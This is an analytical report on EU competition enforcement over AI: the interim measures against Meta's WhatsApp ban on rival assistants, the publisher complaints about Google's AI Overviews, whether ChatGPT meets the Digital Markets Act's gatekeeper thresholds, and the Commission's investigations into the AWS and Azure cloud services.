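The European Publishers Council complained to the Commission about Google's AI Overviews in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026). Five French organisations announced another complaint on 29 October, arguing that publishers still had no effective control over their content. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the organisations had not published the complaint and that their public statement gave no traffic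 figures. Outsiders therefore cannot judge from the statement how many readers the French sites have lost. The Commission does not appear to have sent Google a statement of objections, which sets out formal charges.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies used it to let people chat with their assistants inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose assistants from the interface from 15 January 2026, which left its own Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 4 December.

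The Commission then considered interim measures, orders that bind a company while an antitrust investigation continues. To impose them, it must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law, and that action is urgent because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm. The second condition addresses the same concern as Vestager's argument about tipping.

The Commission sent Meta a statement of objections on 9 February 2026. Meta replied on 2 March and said two days later that it would let the assistants back in for a fee. The Commission considered that the fee had the same effect as the ban and issued further charges on 15 April (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). It also extended the investigation to Italy, which it had left out because the Italian authority had its own case.

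On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. If Meta breaches the order, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order lasts until the final decision or, at the latest, June 2029.

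Meta called the order overreach, arguing that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free while European businesses paid for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some force, because the order does not distinguish between OpenAI and a small start-up. But Meta had offered the assistants free access until it changed its policy. Ribera said the new fee was too high for competitors to sustain, although Chan notes that she gave no details.

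Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, a summary of the full decision. Meta appealed to the General Court in August, as its lawyers at Slaughter and May confirmed. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order, and the court does not appear to have suspended it or ruled on the appeal.

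Whether rival assistants need access to WhatsApp could matter most in the main case. The law firm Steptoe expects that the Commission will have to show that access is indispensable to competing assistants and that losing it eliminates effective competition. ChatGPT reaches a huge audience through its own app and website, so WhatsApp is hardly indispensable to OpenAI. A small assistant that people know mainly from messaging apps has a better argument that it needs access.

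But the Commission may not have to prove indispensability. In Android Auto (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that this test does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies' use as well as its own. The Commission similarly described WhatsApp's interface as infrastructure that Meta developed for third parties and had previously opened to them. If the courts accept the comparison, Meta will find it harder to defend itself by arguing that the assistants can reach users in other ways.

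### Can case-by-case enforcement keep up?

The Commission issued its order just over six months after opening the investigation. That is fast for EU antitrust; the Google Shopping investigation took more than six years to reach a decision. The order was only the second of its kind since the Commission gained this power in 2004. The first came in a 2019 case against the chip maker Broadcom. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* attributes the rarity of these orders to the strict legal test.

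The Commission's order was late relative to the pace of the market. It came nearly five months after Meta's ban took effect, although Meta had given three months' notice. Assistants faced an outright ban for seven weeks and then a fee that, in the Commission's view, excluded them just as effectively. Italy's authority imposed its own interim measures in December 2025, before the ban began. Tech Policy Press reports that Italy and Brazil both secured exemptions from Meta's policy, and that a complainant in the EU case saw their speed as evidence of the Commission's delays. Norton Rose Fulbright called the Commission's enforcement fast but ranked it third.

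Some of the delay came from procedures that protect the accused company. Meta had a right to see the evidence and reply, and when it replaced the ban with a fee, the Commission had to assess the new policy and bring new charges. Skipping such steps can backfire in court. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, judges suspended them within months because of serious doubts about the legal reasoning, and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

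Ribera said the Commission would use interim measures again in similar circumstances. The WhatsApp case was unusually well suited to them, because Meta only had to return to its earlier terms. Restoring the earlier position would be much harder after a developer had trained a model on disputed videos. The Commission has imposed no interim measures in the Google case, and in July 2026, more than seven months after that investigation began, Google launched AI Overviews in France.

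## Whether the Digital Markets Act covers AI services and cloud

The DMA, which EU legislators adopted in 2022, does not require the Commission to define a market or prove harm. Once the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, the company has six months to comply with about twenty duties. Whether the law covers an AI product therefore depends mainly on designation.

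### How designation works

The closed list of core platform services has ten entries: search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, online advertising, and intermediation services such as marketplaces and app stores. A company is a gatekeeper for one of these services if it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, the service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and the company's position is entrenched and durable or soon will be.

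The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company meets the criteria for a gatekeeper if it passes certain numerical thresholds. The company must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. A company that meets these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, and it can try to rebut the presumption.

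If a company does not meet the thresholds, the Commission can open a market investigation and apply the three underlying criteria directly. It can also designate a company whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, in which case only some of the duties apply. This power to designate early is the closest the DMA comes to Vestager's argument for acting before a market tips.

By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026). None of the 23 was a virtual assistant or a cloud service, the two categories that matter most for AI companies outside search.

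### Where AI products fit

An AI feature can be part of a service that is already designated under the Act, as AI Overviews are part of Google Search. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers on its 2026 review of the law, confirms Vestager's view that the duties cover AI that is an integral part of a designated service. What counts as integral can be unclear. Google uses its Gemini models in Search but also offers a separate Gemini app. The app is not a designated service, although Google's duties for Android help rival assistants on the same phones.

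A stand-alone AI product can also fit an existing category. The DMA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. A chatbot comes close to that definition if it looks up answers on the live web, but not if it relies only on its training. A virtual assistant is software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. This excludes a chatbot that only drafts text but may include one that books a hotel through a connected app. Developers have moved their chatbots closer to both definitions by adding web search and the ability to carry out tasks.

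Some AI businesses fit neither description. A frontier developer may sell access to its model to software companies, which build their own products on it and deal with users directly. Lawyers could argue that this is a form of cloud computing, but the argument is much weaker if customers run the model on their own machines. The Commission can propose a new category for such businesses after a market investigation, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to adopt it as legislation.

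### Running ChatGPT through the thresholds

OpenAI has reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function. The table treats that function as a search engine and applies the thresholds to it.

| Requirement | Threshold | ChatGPT search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial size | €7.5 billion EU turnover in each of three years, or €75 billion market value | OpenAI worth about $500 billion in October 2025 | Met |
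| Reach | Three member states | Available across the EU | Met |
| End users | 45 million a month | 159.1 million a month | Met |
| Business users | 10,000 a year | No published figure | Unknown |
| Duration | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years | Launched in October 2024 | Unmet |

The valuation follows from the announced value of Microsoft's 27% stake. The number of end users is about 3.5 times the threshold, so only a very large difference in counting methods would bring it below.

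For a search engine, business users are companies whose websites it indexes. ChatGPT probably draws on far more than 10,000 European business sites, but OpenAI could argue that sites it finds through another company's index don't count. If the Commission classed ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, the business users would instead be developers whose software people can reach through ChatGPT.

The three-year requirement is the clear obstacle. OpenAI reported only about 41 million EU search users for the six months to March 2025, so 2025 is the earliest year that could count, and the presumption could apply in 2028 at the earliest. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 could help the Commission if it treated the whole product as an assistant, but the early versions gave almost no access to other services.

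The Commission would therefore have to open a market investigation to designate ChatGPT sooner. The size of ChatGPT's audience is good evidence that it is a gateway but weaker evidence that it has an entrenched position, because people who adopted a new service within two years might leave it just as quickly. Designation would also burden one of the few companies that seriously threaten Google's position in search.

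The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online content. Like the DMA's threshold, the DSA's strictest tier starts at 45 million monthly users, but it has no three-year requirement and no minimum number of business users. Companies in that tier must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and minors, but the DSA does not require OpenAI to give competitors access to anything. However, the two laws define a search engine in almost the same words, so a company that accepts that label under the DSA will find it harder to reject under the DMA.

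### The 2026 review and the arguments over reform

The Commission had to review the DMA by May 2026. It published its findings on 28 April and proposed no amendment, so the law still has no category for generative AI and its designation criteria are unchanged. The Commission said it would assess whether certain AI services should be designated as gatekeepers in the virtual assistant category, and whether AI requires targeted changes to the law later. Its concerns included equal access to operating systems, gatekeepers favouring their own AI, and rivals' access to data and cloud computing.

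The Commission prefers to enforce the present rules first. France's competition authority had taken a similar position in June 2024, when it recommended that the Commission consider designating companies that offer AI models through the cloud. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* supports using the existing law against Amazon and Microsoft, which it accuses of locking in customers and extracting rents from European businesses and governments. The best argument for this approach is that amending the DMA could take years. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, and gatekeepers first had to comply in March 2024. An amendment that took as long would first bind companies in about mid-2029.

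Supporters of extending the law can use the same dates to argue that legislators should start now. Several unnamed respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the Commission to expand certain duties for cloud services. Supporters can argue for a generative AI category because the current definitions depend on what a product does for a user at a given moment, and a developer could become indispensable to thousands of businesses without running a search engine or an assistant. But legislators would have to define the category before anyone knows which AI services will become gateways. A definition written around chatbots in 2024 would have missed much of what agents now do.

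Gatekeepers want the EU to limit its regulation. Apple called for the repeal of the DMA in September 2025, and had earlier delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the law's interoperability requirements. Europeans lost out by getting those features later than Americans, but it is harder to say how much of the delay the law made necessary, because Apple decided when to release them and had an interest in making the DMA unpopular. The Commission concedes in its review that users may see less seamless integration between services, but regards this as minor compared with the benefit of more choice.

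Much of this disagreement is about whether the existing duties work for AI. The Commission's two proceedings against Google offer the most direct test.

### Android and search data

On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two specification proceedings to spell out how Google, as a gatekeeper, must meet its duties. The Commission was not accusing Google of breaking the law. It had six months to complete each proceeding.

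The Android proceeding concerned a gatekeeper's duty to give other companies free and effective access to the features its own services use. An assistant is much more useful if it can respond to a spoken phrase, read the screen or act inside other apps, and the operating system controls whether it can. Google could let a rival's app into its store and still keep the best features for Gemini. The Commission resolved this proceeding in July with the binding measures on equal access for rival AI services.

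The search-data proceeding concerned Google's duty to share data with competing search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The data show what people searched for, which results they saw and which they clicked. A rival can use them to learn which pages answer a question well, which is difficult without a large audience. Google must first anonymise personal data, which can destroy much of the value. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, complained in 2024 that Google's method left out about 99% of search queries. Small competitors most need help with rare queries, which are also the most likely to identify someone.

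The Commission also had to consider whether AI chatbot providers qualify for Google's search data. The duty to share it benefits only companies that provide search engines, so OpenAI would gain from having ChatGPT recognised as one, but this would also bring it closer to designation. The wording of the duty does not exclude large companies, so Google could end up supplying data to a developer with far more money than the small search engines that legislators had in mind. The Android measures do not settle this question, which belongs to the separate proceeding on search data.

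Google objected to both proceedings when they opened. It said that Android was open by design, that it already licensed search data to competitors, and that further rules could compromise privacy, security and innovation. The privacy concern is most convincing for search data and for assistants that read the screen. But it does not justify giving Gemini access that an equally secure competitor lacks.

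### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

Cloud computing has been on the DMA's list of core platform services from the start. Amazon and Microsoft easily exceed the law's financial thresholds, but their cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure, do not meet all the numerical tests. The likely reason is the way the law counts users. Cloud providers sell mostly to businesses, so they cannot count consumers the way a marketplace counts its shoppers. Someone who watches a film from a streaming company that rents AWS servers probably does not count as an AWS user, because that person has no dealings with Amazon.

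The Commission opened three investigations on 18 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two examine whether AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers despite missing the thresholds, and the third examines whether the DMA's duties can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing. The Dutch authority, ACM, is helping with all three.

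On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that it should designate them. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes AWS and Azure as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU. It cites their turnover and investment, their entrenched customers and the high cost of switching. The announcement gives no market shares or user numbers, so outsiders cannot check how close either service came to the thresholds.

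The Commission concluded that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider. It also found that AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large part of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. For example, a business that already stores its data on AWS can add an AI model there without moving anything, but each addition makes a later move more expensive.

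But AI can also weaken a cloud provider's hold on its customers. On the day the Commission opened its investigations, Microsoft announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude models, which Amazon and Google already sold through their clouds. A customer who wants Claude can therefore choose among the three largest providers. This makes exclusive models a weaker explanation for the position of AWS and Azure, and switching costs a stronger one.

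Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's cloud business and its Gemini models, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. The Commission started elsewhere because Google's cloud is smaller. But if customers now choose a cloud provider for its AI, a company with its own frontier models and chips is an obvious candidate for the next investigation. The complaint does not show that Azure falls short of the criteria.

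AWS argued that the EU already regulates cloud through its Data Act and that further rules could deter investment (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). The Data Act requires cloud providers of every size to remove obstacles to switching and bans them from charging customers to switch from 12 January 2027. The Commission therefore has a good reason not to repeat these rules. But a ban on switching fees does little to help a customer who has built its software around one provider's tools, and the Data Act does not generally stop a provider from favouring its own AI products.

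The Commission had not taken a final decision by 6 December 2026, when Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources had told Reuters it would name both services. On 2 October, Stan had relayed a Bloomberg report that designation was planned for November but could slip. The delay does not end the investigations, since the DMA's 12-month period is a target. If the Commission designates the companies in December, they will have until June 2027 to comply.

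### What the duties can achieve

Designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers would do less for cloud customers than some of the coverage suggests. The interoperability duty in the Android proceeding applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants, although Stan writes that gatekeepers must work with rival services. The duty to share search data does not apply to cloud either. AWS and Azure would have to let customers take their data elsewhere, stop using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, and avoid restricting people who want to switch. The Commission's third investigation could lead to duties designed for cloud. The Commission can update existing duties through a delegated act, which is faster than adding a new category because it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche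 Pflichten auferlegen*, reported on 30 November that the Commission wanted to impose additional duties on both services.

Some DMA duties resemble the rules for utilities such as electricity grids and telephone networks. A utility regulator typically makes the owner of a network open it to competitors on equal terms, without first proving an abuse. The Android measures work in much the same way. Utility regulators often go further by setting prices, limiting profits, or requiring the owner to serve every customer or build new capacity. The DMA does none of this for cloud computing, so even after designation, Microsoft would not have to reserve scarce AI chips for a competing developer or rent them out at a regulated price.

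The DMA allows structural remedies, such as the forced sale of a business, only after systematic non-compliance. The Commission must have issued at least three non-compliance decisions against the same gatekeeper within eight years, and the gatekeeper must have maintained, strengthened or extended its position. The Commission must then complete a market investigation and show that the remedy is proportionate and necessary. It could instead temporarily ban the company from buying other businesses in the affected digital services, which might stop purchases of AI start-ups too small for ordinary merger review. By April 2026 the Commission had issued only two non-compliance decisions, one against Apple and one against Meta.

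Under antitrust law, the Commission can impose a structural remedy after a single infringement, but it must show that no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or that any equally effective one would burden the company more than the structural remedy.
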